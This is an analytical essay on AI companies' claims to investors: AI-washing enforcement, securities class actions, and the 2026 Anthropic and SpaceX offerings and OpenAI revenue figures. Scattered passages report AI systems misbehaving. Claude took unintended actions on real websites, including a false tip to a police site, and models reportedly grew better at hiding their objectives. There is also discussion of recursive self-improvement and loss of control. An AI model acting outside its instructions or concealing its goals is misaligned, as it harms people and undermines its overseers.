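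AI companies have been accused of hiding a slowdown, but securities law doesn't always require them to disclose one. Under Rule 10b-5, a company can generally keep a disappointing training run to itself unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. A prospectus, however, must disclose known trends that are important to the business. A company could also mislead investors by warning that its models "may" stop improving when it already knows that they have. In May 2026, in a case about the clothing retailer Gap, an appeals court said that a warning can be misleading if it leads reasonable investors to think a problem hasn't happened yet. The court still ruled for Gap, because everyone knows that clothing shops sometimes misjudge demand. A stalled model would probably be harder to excuse as a routine risk, though none of the cases described here decided that question.

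### What regulators and prosecutors have proved or alleged

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* reports that Delphia had said its AI could spot future winners among companies and trends, while Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found both claims false and misleading. PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations* reports that Delphia paid $225,000 of the $400,000 in total fines. Both firms were trying to attract clients, so their cases are weak evidence about companies that sell their own shares.

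Presto Automation sold an AI system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and it went public in 2022 by merging with a listed shell company. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had at first failed to disclose that another company owned and ran the speech recognition. Presto had later claimed that its own version eliminated the need for human order-takers, although people still had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto settled, and the SEC imposed no fine because the company had cooperated and was in poor financial condition.

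The case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, is more serious. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Saniger told investors Nate's AI completed online purchases without human help, apart from a few unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and told staff it was a trade secret.

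Nate raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2022, according to the SEC's (2025) civil complaint, filed alongside the criminal charges. Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) notes that Saniger also sold some of his own shares to an investor. If the allegations are true, he had both motives in the simple model, since he was selling new shares to fund the company and his own shares for himself. Saniger is presumed innocent, and no plea or verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

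The leading cases of 2026 have concerned customers and revenue as much as AI. Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment company Joonko, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in September. Raz raised about $27 million by inventing customers and revenue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud*. When an investor grew suspicious and asked for figures, Raz sent a forged bank statement and fake purchase orders. In August the start-up GenesisAI and its founder settled charges that they had misrepresented projected revenue, the company's valuation and customer demand, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026).

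CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) reports that in April prosecutors charged the chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines with defrauding investors and banks. The company, once worth $2.4 billion, went bankrupt in December 2024.

Some cases that mention leading AI companies do not concern those companies' claims. In September 2026 the SEC accused a New York fund adviser of misappropriating at least $1.27 million from funds tied to SpaceX and OpenAI shares, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026). The alleged fraud exploited the public's eagerness to own AI shares and required no false statement by either company.

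The Joonko case shows that people do lie to raise money for AI companies. The Nate case, if the charges hold up, shows how they can fake the technology. Nate's customers would have had trouble noticing, because their purchases arrived whether a machine or a person had placed the order.

These cases can't show how common such lies are. Investigators mostly hear about companies that collapse or arouse an investor's suspicion, so they are unlikely to hear about one that exaggerated and then succeeded. The number of cases also depends on how hard regulators look. Alston & Bird (2026) mention reduced SEC enforcement in 2026, so a year with few cases is not necessarily one in which few companies lied.

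### Lawsuits by investors

Investors bring most securities lawsuits. In a class action, one or a few of them sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares during a certain period. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks these suits with Stanford Law School, counted seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025, and 15 in just the first half of 2026.

Other counts differ because "AI-related" has no fixed meaning. Cornerstone counts 52 suits for 2021 to 2025, while the consulting firm CRA counts 80. Shah and colleagues removed cases without specific allegations about AI from Stanford's list, which left 51 between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 33 alleged AI washing. CRA's broader sample runs to March 2026 and includes 87 suits. Only 37 of them alleged AI washing, while 67 concerned demand for AI products or the company's ability to sell them. Five of Cornerstone's 15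 suits in early 2026 involved data centres.

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* gives the status of older suits as of 2025. The numbers of AI suits below are calculated from its percentages.

| Year filed | AI-related suits | Dismissed | Settled | Continuing | Dismissal rate of other suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 56% |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 51% |
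| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 46% |
| 2024 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 36% |

Judges had dismissed 14 of the 36 AI-related suits. They would have dismissed about 16 at the rates for other suits, so AI cases have been dismissed about as often as the rest. Cooley's *Securities class action trends in 2025* (2026) suggests that dismissals have risen as courts have become familiar with AI. That may be right, but the pattern would change if one or two cases had gone differently.

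A complaint contains one side's allegations, and lawyers often file one soon after a share price falls. The lending company Upstart lost 95% of its peak value of $30.3 billion, and investors claimed that its AI needed more human help than the company had admitted and that its model had performed badly as interest rates rose. A lender could lose much of its value when rates rise even if it had described its AI accurately.

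A dismissal doesn't show that the company told the truth, either. At that stage the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. In a fraud case, those facts must be specific and strongly suggest intent, and investors usually have to find them before they can demand the company's internal documents. A suit over a false statement about an unreleased model could therefore easily be dismissed if no insider had spoken out. Judges also dismiss claims over statements that were exaggerated but vague.

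Settlements are hard to interpret too, since a company may pay to avoid the cost of a trial. Shah and colleagues found eight settlements of AI-related suits. The median was about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. The largest, by the self-driving truck company TuSimple, was $189 million. A $4 million penalty alone would be negligible for a company raising billions.

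Very few securities cases reach a jury. Three did in the first half of 2026, and in one the jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about fake accounts on Twitter. Musk was trying to buy the company at the time, and investors said his statements had pushed down its share price. The theory predicts that buyers will understate a company's value in this way.

CRA found that a quarter of AI-related suits included a claim under Section 11, a higher proportion than among securities suits generally. This is weak evidence of a link between exaggeration and share sales, because investors can bring a Section 11 claim only if a company has sold shares through a registration statement, and 13 of the 22 suits with such claims date from 2021 and 2022, after a boom in new listings. In the first half of 2026, only one of the 15 suits Cornerstone counted included a Section 11 claim.

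### Why frontier developers are missing from these cases

None of the cases above depended on a frontier developer's claim about what its model could do. The closest is a 2025 suit accusing Apple of advertising AI features when it had no working prototype. Other relevant suits may be under way. Two of the suits filed in early 2026 involved combined market losses of $1,235 billion, so at least one defendant must be among the world's most valuable companies. However, the size of the losses doesn't show what the company had claimed.

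Vagueness probably accounts for part of the gap. A judge might well treat OpenAI's statement that Codex gives people "the power of a top engineer" as puffery. More precise claims can also be hard to disprove. OpenAI could defend its FrontierMath score, for instance, by saying it had tested a different version of o3 from the one it released.

Private ownership also helps explain the lack of cases, mainly because investors in OpenAI and Anthropic had little to sue over while each funding round raised the value of their shares. They could also examine the business before investing, and a lawsuit would have damaged a company they partly owned. But private ownership can't explain the absence of a case over Llama 4, because Meta has been listed since 2012. Meta's investors would have struggled to show that a flattering leaderboard entry had moved the share price of a company that makes most of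 its money from advertising.

The claims may also have been mostly accurate. The small gaps Epoch found give some support to this explanation for benchmark scores, but not for predictions about future models. The lack of a court case adds almost no evidence, since the other explanations would also account for it.

Now that SpaceX and Anthropic are listed, a sharp fall in either company's shares would probably bring lawsuits within weeks, whether or not the company had exaggerated. The useful evidence would come later, if a judge let a case proceed and investors obtained the company's internal test results from the time it made its claims.

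## What AI companies told investors around the 2026 share offerings

If liability makes companies careful, a company should word its prospectus more cautiously than its blog posts or interviews. Anthropic and SpaceX both kept talking in public while preparing documents that investors could sue over, so the two kinds of statement can be compared. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May 2026. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, published its prospectus on 26 October, and amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. OpenAI had also filed by June, according to Michael Parekh's *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026), but its draft is still confidential. Most of what it tells investors about its finances reaches the public through unnamed sources.

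### Statements on the same subjects

| Subject | In the prospectus | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Present abilities | Anthropic: its models "write a large and growing share of our code" | Anthropic's product announcement: Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index |
| Pace of progress | Anthropic, 2 November: it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On 10 November: it had met it | Anthropic's August risk report, which the independent evaluator METR later said had understated the acceleration |
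| Self-improving AI | Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reads it: it will lose to rivals unless its AI speeds up its own development | Amodei, 30 November: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities |
| Market size | SpaceX: AI is a $26.5 trillion opportunity | SpaceX's third-quarter results: $7.56 billion of revenue from AI |
| Danger | Anthropic: AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Amodei: a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity |
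| Third-quarter profit | Anthropic: an operating loss of $567 million | A Bloomberg report: an adjusted operating margin of 11% |

The product announcement is the more precise of the two about present abilities. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's, so outsiders can repeat the test. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check how much of its code Claude writes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the sentence about Claude's share of the code from a warning that a misbehaving model could damage the company's own systems. An investor may still read that sentence as good news about the product.

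Anthropic strengthened its wording on the pace of progress within eight days. On 5 November, between the two amendments, METR published an estimate, based on the company's internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its definition, and that it was relying more on what it expected from future models than on what it had seen in current ones.

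If the theory is right, the boldest version of such a claim should appear in an interview. But Anthropic also had a legal reason to drop the word "may". As the Gap case showed, a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. The claim is still hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How readers disagreed about Anthropic's filing

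Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. In his view, the company mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly, treats making AI behave as intended like any other engineering problem, and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

Nolan, by contrast, called the warnings perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public. They fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they behave as intended. It also warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counts nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself.

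These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with its own earlier statements. Few firms tell investors that their product might end humanity, so Nolan is right that the filing is unusual. But the filing's "could pose" is much milder than odds of 10–25%, which supports Mowshowitz. Lawyers would probably have advised against printing such odds. Blunt statements had also begun to cause trouble. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause the IPO, citing its public statements that AI may be developing faster than society can control it.

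Chakravorti complains instead that Anthropic explains how AI could harm its shareholders but says little about harm to everyone else. He writes that the filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing their skills. Anthropic focuses on shareholders partly because a prospectus exists to inform people buying shares. It also lists its openness about risk as a danger to shareholders, warning that its statements "may be used against us in litigation".

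Mowshowitz's other main conclusion, which matters more for the critics' argument, is that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, a slowdown in progress would undermine the plan on which people bought the shares, and the company would have more to lose by admitting one. Anthropic also took a legal risk by making the claim about its rivals in an IPO prospectus, where the safe harbour for forecasts doesn't apply.

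### SpaceX's $26.5 trillion market

SpaceX made the largest claim in either prospectus. It told investors it had identified the "largest actionable total addressable market" in human history, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. A total addressable market is what a company could sell if it won every possible customer. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX put this market at $28.5 trillion, with AI making up 93% and rockets, satellite internet and mobile service most of the rest.

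If SpaceX's $26.5 trillion estimate of the AI market refers to annual sales, it is not far below the output of the entire US economy. SpaceX's own AI revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter, which comes to about $30 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of 1% of that market. SpaceX attributes most of the market to AI applications for businesses, but much of its AI revenue comes from renting out computers. Anthropic alone pays $1.25 billion a month for its lease. If SpaceX charged that rate for the whole quarter and counted it as AI revenue, the lease accounted for about half of the quarter's total.

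The threat of liability did little to restrain this claim, presumably because a court would have trouble finding it false. Nobody knows how much businesses will eventually spend on AI, and SpaceX didn't promise to win any particular share of that spending. A prospectus may therefore be no more cautious about the distant future than an interview is.

SpaceX was more specific about its present business. Citing the filing, the investor Tunguz reports that its social network, X, had 550 million monthly users, of whom 117 million used its Grok chatbot's features. SpaceX also warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could bring regulatory trouble. It had set aside $530 million for possible losses from lawsuits, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

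A company's figures are sometimes inflated after it publishes them. TechRepublic relayed a report that SpaceX spent about $20 billion on AI in 2025. In Tunguz's breakdown, SpaceX's capital spending totaled $20.7 billion, of which $12.7 billion was for AI, so someone probably mistook the total for AI spending.

### Anthropic's $9 billion run rate

Six days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Scherer argued in *Block the IPO* (2026) that the SEC should stop the offering because nobody could trust the company's financial statements. Part of his case concerns the $9 billion run rate Anthropic reported for the end of 2025, which was far above its revenue for that year.

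A run rate describes the latest month or so, while a year's revenue includes the months when the company was much smaller. If a run rate grows smoothly by a factor of g over a year and ends at R, the revenue for that year is:

R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With ninefold growth, the fraction is 0.889/2.197, or about 40%.

| Growth in run rate over the year | Year's revenue as a share of the final run rate | Revenue if the final run rate is $9bn |
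|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $9.0bn |
| Twofold | 72% | $6.5bn |
| Fourfold | 54% | $4.9bn |
| Ninefold | 40% | $3.6bn |
| Sixteenfold | 34% | $3.0bn |

Anthropic's run rate was roughly $1 billion at the start of 2025, so an honest company in its position would have reported revenue of around $3.6 billion, or about 40% of its final run rate. According to Huxiu, the prospectus lists $4.585 billion, or 51%. The share is higher because revenue grew fastest early in the year.

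As a second check, subtracting revenue for the first three quarters from the year's total leaves about $2.0 billion for the fourth, an annual rate of $8.2 billion. Revenue was then growing by nearly half each quarter, so the annual rate in December should have been a little over $9 billion. The prospectus therefore supports Anthropic's figure, though Scherer's suspicion was reasonable when the company published only run rates.

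The calculation can't show whether Anthropic should count its partners' share of sales, because both figures presumably include it. A run rate is also accurate only if customers keep spending as much as they did last month. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by usage, most of whom could presumably cut back quickly.

Scherer also writes that listed companies must publish audited accounts every quarter. In a later article, *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (2026), he calls Anthropic's 2026 results unreliable because nobody has formally audited them. In the United States, though, auditors normally audit only a company's annual accounts and review the quarterly ones less thoroughly. It was therefore normal for Anthropic's figures to be unaudited, and the company is liable for errors in them anyway. Scherer's criticism about the compute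 commitments is better supported. Anthropic left the total blank in October, and investors did not learn that it was about $895 billion until 2 November, some two weeks before the shares were priced.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Even the 47% figure may make the end of the third quarter look better than it was.

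Anthropic's revenue run rate was $47 billion in late May and had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). That is growth of about 18% a month. If $65 billion was twelve times July's revenue, Anthropic took in $5.4 billion that month. It reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the quarter, which leaves an average of about $5.8 billion for August and September. In that case, growth would have fallen to about 4% a month. If the July figure reflected only the last days of the month, the later growth was nearer 10% a month, still well below the earlier rate.

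Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on competition. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some customers objected to how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model, a problem the prospectus discusses. He also mentions claims that demand is usually weak in those months. If he is right, Anthropic's sales slowed partly because another company's AI had improved, which is little evidence of a technical plateau.

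Investors had to guess how long the slowdown would last. In late October, Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's 2027 revenue would be about $82 billion if the slowdown continued, and $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates the firm had measured from the filing. Assuming revenue then grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade, investors who bought at the $2 trillion valuation reported in the press at the time would have earned less than on US government bonds in the $82 billion case, and more than 11% a year in the $193 billion case.

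Rijo notes that the 2 November amendment still had a blank for the 31 October run rate. This may be because only two days had passed since the end of October, though a sceptic might suspect that growth had slowed since the spring, when it was very fast and Anthropic publicised its run rate.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

On 29 September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), written for Axios, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, citing people familiar with its finances. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. Sources said the first number had been raised to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

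Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30. A developer that reports gross sales shows $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, while one that reports net sales shows $70 of revenue and the same profit. US accounting rules generally require gross reporting if the developer controls the service until the customer receives it, and net reporting if the cloud company does. Two developers with different contracts can therefore follow the rules and report very different revenue for similar business.

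Other figures offer a rough check on whether OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion or $70 billion. The News International says the rate had risen by more than 70% since the start of July. If it rose 70% to $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion. The average of those two rates is about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion for the quarter. If it rose 70% to $70 billion, the same calculation gives about $14 billion for the quarter. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion, which fits the lower run rate, unless partners' sales account for the difference.

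The higher figure, $70 billion, had a legitimate use in comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year, so the companies were roughly level if both counted sales gross. Comparing Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net one would have made Anthropic look far ahead. The mistake was publishing the higher figure without saying that it followed a different method.

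It's also unclear how much of the blame belongs to OpenAI. The headline of Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, points to its shareholders. Shareholders gain if others think the company is worth more, and an unnamed source has little to fear from securities law. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion by year-end. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, though OpenAI said revenue was "rapidly growing". If both figures are net, the run rate would have to grow by about 40% in December to meet the forecast.

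### An $81 billion loss that was mostly not spending

News reports mentioned Anthropic's first-half net loss of $80.7 billion near the top of their stories, though most of the loss came from revaluing the company's convertible notes. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time. If the shares rise to $300, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion. It has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

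Revaluations of this kind made up $72.4 billion of the loss. The operating loss was $0.7 billion, and other items outside the operating business made up the remaining $7.7 billion, approximately. By the end of September, the net loss for the year had reached $104 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

The revaluation loss partly reflects a real cost to the older shareholders. In the example, a company that had waited until its shares were worth $300 could have raised the same $1 billion by issuing 3.3 million shares instead of 10 million. But the loss grew as investors valued the company more highly, and it is almost no guide to whether Anthropic can sell Claude for more than it costs to run.

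Companies also publish adjusted profits, which leave out some costs. Anthropic's first-half operating loss becomes an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. For the third quarter, Bloomberg reported an 11% adjusted margin, which implied an adjusted profit of nearly $1.9 billion. The amendment a few days later showed an operating loss of $567 million. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations probably explains most of the difference. Bloomberg's revenue figure was accurate to within 1%, but investors who saw only its report would have thought the quarter more profitable than it was. The amendment also showed that Anthropic had spent $5.0 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

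### Announcements around the offering

The table shows Anthropic's offering alongside its main announcements about models, research and safety.

| Date in 2026 | Step in the offering | Other announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft | |
| 9 October | | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |
| 26 October | Public prospectus | |
| 2 November | Amendment with third-quarter results | |
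| 9 November | | Release of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 10 November | Price range, and start of meetings with investors | |
| 17 November | Final amendment before pricing | |
| 18 November | Pricing | |
| 19 November | First trading | |
| 20 November | | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 30 November | | Delay to training the next model |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before it began pitching the shares. According to Parekh, the valuation under discussion had fallen from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before Anthropic settled on a range, so the company had reason to welcome good news. The model was also strong, and set a record on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. But OpenAI had no public offering under way, and by 17 November it had a model that roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Developers in such a close race have reason to release a model as soon as it is ready, whether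 or not they are selling shares.

The offering also had so many steps that some news was bound to fall near one. Of the 26 days from 26 October to 20 November, 13 were within one day of a step in the table. Two announcements made on random days would both have fallen that close a quarter of the time, which is far too often for the dates of Fable 5.2 and the Riemann proof to be evidence of a plan.

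On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. But Mowshowitz had taken the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let evaluators into the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. People who bought shares on 18 November might have wanted to know about the delay, though whether Anthropic should have told them depends on when it made the decision. The omission doesn't seem to have hurt buyers at first, since the shares closed on 30 November at their highest price since the listing.

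The timing of the bad news is also consistent with either side of the argument. On 9 October, 17 days before it published the prospectus, Anthropic reported that Claude had acted in ways nobody intended on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. A company trying only to make its offering look good might have kept quiet, or it might have published the news early because it expected to have to tell investors anyway. Establishing a motive would require records of when each model, proof or decision was ready and who chose the date of the announcement.

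### Whether listing made the claims more careful

Anthropic's announcements about the offering were restrained. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft registration statement in a few sentences and cited the rule that allows such notices. Its October notice gave little more than the exchange, the share symbol and the addresses of two banks. In April, it had written far more boastfully about its deal with Google and Broadcom. But lawyers write notices of this kind for every IPO, and Anthropic kept publishing test scores for new models.

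Anthropic's financial disclosures became more complete but not obviously more truthful, because the run rates it had given as a private company held up when it published its accounts. OpenAI may not have been the source of its $70 billion figure, which was calculated using Anthropic's method, so the figure may not be an example of the looser talk one would expect about a private company.

There is little sign that listing made either company more cautious about the technology. Anthropic strengthened its claim about accelerating progress during the offering, with some support from METR, and SpaceX included a $26.5 trillion market estimate in the document that carries the most liability. The clearest difference is that Anthropic wrote about danger more mildly for investors than Amodei has in public, and described Claude's abilities more vaguely to them than to customers. These examples come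 mostly from passages that journalists found striking, so they may exaggerate the contrast. On this evidence, the offerings gave investors better financial accounts and changed where companies made their claims about AI, but did not make those claims clearly more or less careful.

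## Whether warnings of danger are sales talk, and when firms understate

Anthropic described the dangers of AI more mildly to investors than Amodei has in public. Fear of lawsuits may explain the milder wording, but some critics think the public warnings help sell the company. They reason that people who believe a machine could end civilisation will also believe it can do a great deal of profitable work.

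The argument that warnings of danger are sales talk began as a complaint about technology's critics. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated account of its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. A blog post, *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps promoting to Meta's investors, by which he means the claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. On this view, anyone who warns the public about that power helps Zuckerberg convince investors that it exists.

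Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he complained that researchers who worry about technology study the latest hyped inventions instead of the ones already doing harm. A company that warns about its own product is in a different position because it knows more than its critics and receives the money.

A warning of danger might work better than a boast, because people discount boasts but tend to believe admissions. But it can also frighten investors. Suppose they think a company has a 50% chance of success, and that it would be worth $2 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. They would value it at $1 trillion. An alarming report about its AI raises their estimate of its chance of success to 60%, and the value to $1.2 trillion. If the report also convinces them there is a one-in-four chance that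 the government will block the product, the value falls to $0.9 trillion. The warning raises the company's value only if investors put the chance of a block below one in six.

### "When AI builds itself"

Anthropic submitted its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They warned that AI might become capable of recursive self-improvement, designing and training its own successors, and that humans could then lose control of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the timing led some observers to suspect Anthropic of trying to stir up hype before its IPO.

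Much of the post would also serve as a product demonstration, and a company about to sell shares would want investors to hear it. Favaro and Clark wrote that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase as of May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In one example, Claude took two hours to trace a fault that would normally have taken someone two or three days. They considered it unlikely that progress would stall, writing "We have not yet seen that curve bend."

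But Favaro and Clark also warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. Their opening gives the figure without this caveat, which comes well below it, and Nolan's article leaves the caveat out. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that an engineer's other work limits how much faster coding can help. If engineers spent half their time on other tasks that every piece of code requires, such as deciding what to build, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that Claude also sped up those tasks, or that engineers now write a lot of code they would once have thought not worth writing.

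Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within two weeks both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to go public. But OpenAI had already warned about recursive self-improvement (RSI) in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). After the June post, the idea became fashionable enough for the Japanese company Sakana AI to launch an "RSI Lab", as *RSI Is the New AGI* reports. RSI is associated with losing control of AI, but Sakana apparently didn't expect the name to put people off.

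### What the warnings cost

People feared intelligent machines long before anyone could sell them. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine could design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. AI companies did not invent these fears to sell shares, though they could still repeat them when it suits their interests.

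Recent warnings from outsiders are less independent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz presents Christiano's view as one of several reactions to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which relied on the company's own data.

Warnings can also give others a reason to obstruct a company. In October, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, cited Anthropic's warnings in a letter asking it to pause its IPO. His office oversees the investments of the city's pension funds, so he speaks for the kind of large investor that the warnings would supposedly attract. Anthropic went ahead with the IPO, pricing the shares above its suggested range. The letter was therefore a nuisance at most, though Anthropic could not have known that in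 June.

The government did more damage. On 12 June, eight days after the post, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they stayed off the market until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). There is no evidence that the post prompted this, but a company that repeatedly tells officials its technology may escape control can expect them to scrutinize it.

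David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of wanting regulation to slow down rivals, which Anthropic rejects. If Sacks is right, the prospect of regulation would not deter the company from issuing warnings. Its call for a pause also committed it to very little. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as wanting the world "to have the option" to slow or pause development, and Nolan reports that it would stop only if several well-resourced developers in several countries also stopped under the same conditions.

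### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

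Some people suspected that the warnings were staged ahead of the IPO. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that no bank preparing to sell the shares would want such a headline, and that companies pay to suppress messages like this. The argument is convincing for Coxon and Hubinger, who seem to have spoken for themselves, but less so for the company's years of official warnings, which State of AI says helped distinguish Anthropic from its rivals. Coxon had joined because of its reputation for safety.

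Coxon also told *The Wall Street Journal* that, in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. His sincerity cannot be judged by whether he turns out to be right, since people can be sincerely wrong.

### What each view predicts

| Subject | If warnings are mainly sales talk | If they are mainly sincere | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | They become more frequent before share sales | They follow new results | Yes, by listing a company's warnings by date |
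| Type of danger | They mention dangers that make the AI sound powerful | They also mention failures that make it look bad | Yes |
| Private opinion | Staff are less worried than the company sounds | Staff are at least as worried | Only through leaks, lawsuits or evaluators with access |
| Precautions | The company avoids expensive ones | It accepts some | Partly, because its other plans are secret |

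One post three days after a filing is weak evidence about timing, because Anthropic was raising money or preparing to do so for much of 2026. A researcher would need to examine warnings from several years, including years when the company was neither raising money nor preparing to.

Anthropic has also reported failures that make Claude look bad. In October, it disclosed unintended actions that included Claude submitting a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders. That example would make poor advertising, though the company may have expected the news to come out anyway.

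There is little evidence of what AI companies privately believe, but METR has supplied some. It read both the public and private versions of a report in which Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. If Anthropic were exaggerating in public, the private version should have made more modest claims.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In the public version, published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and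 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence may have been true, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself. But Anthropic's safety policy uses two as the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, so readers had reason to want to know how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If anything, Anthropic's public wording was more modest than its private estimate.

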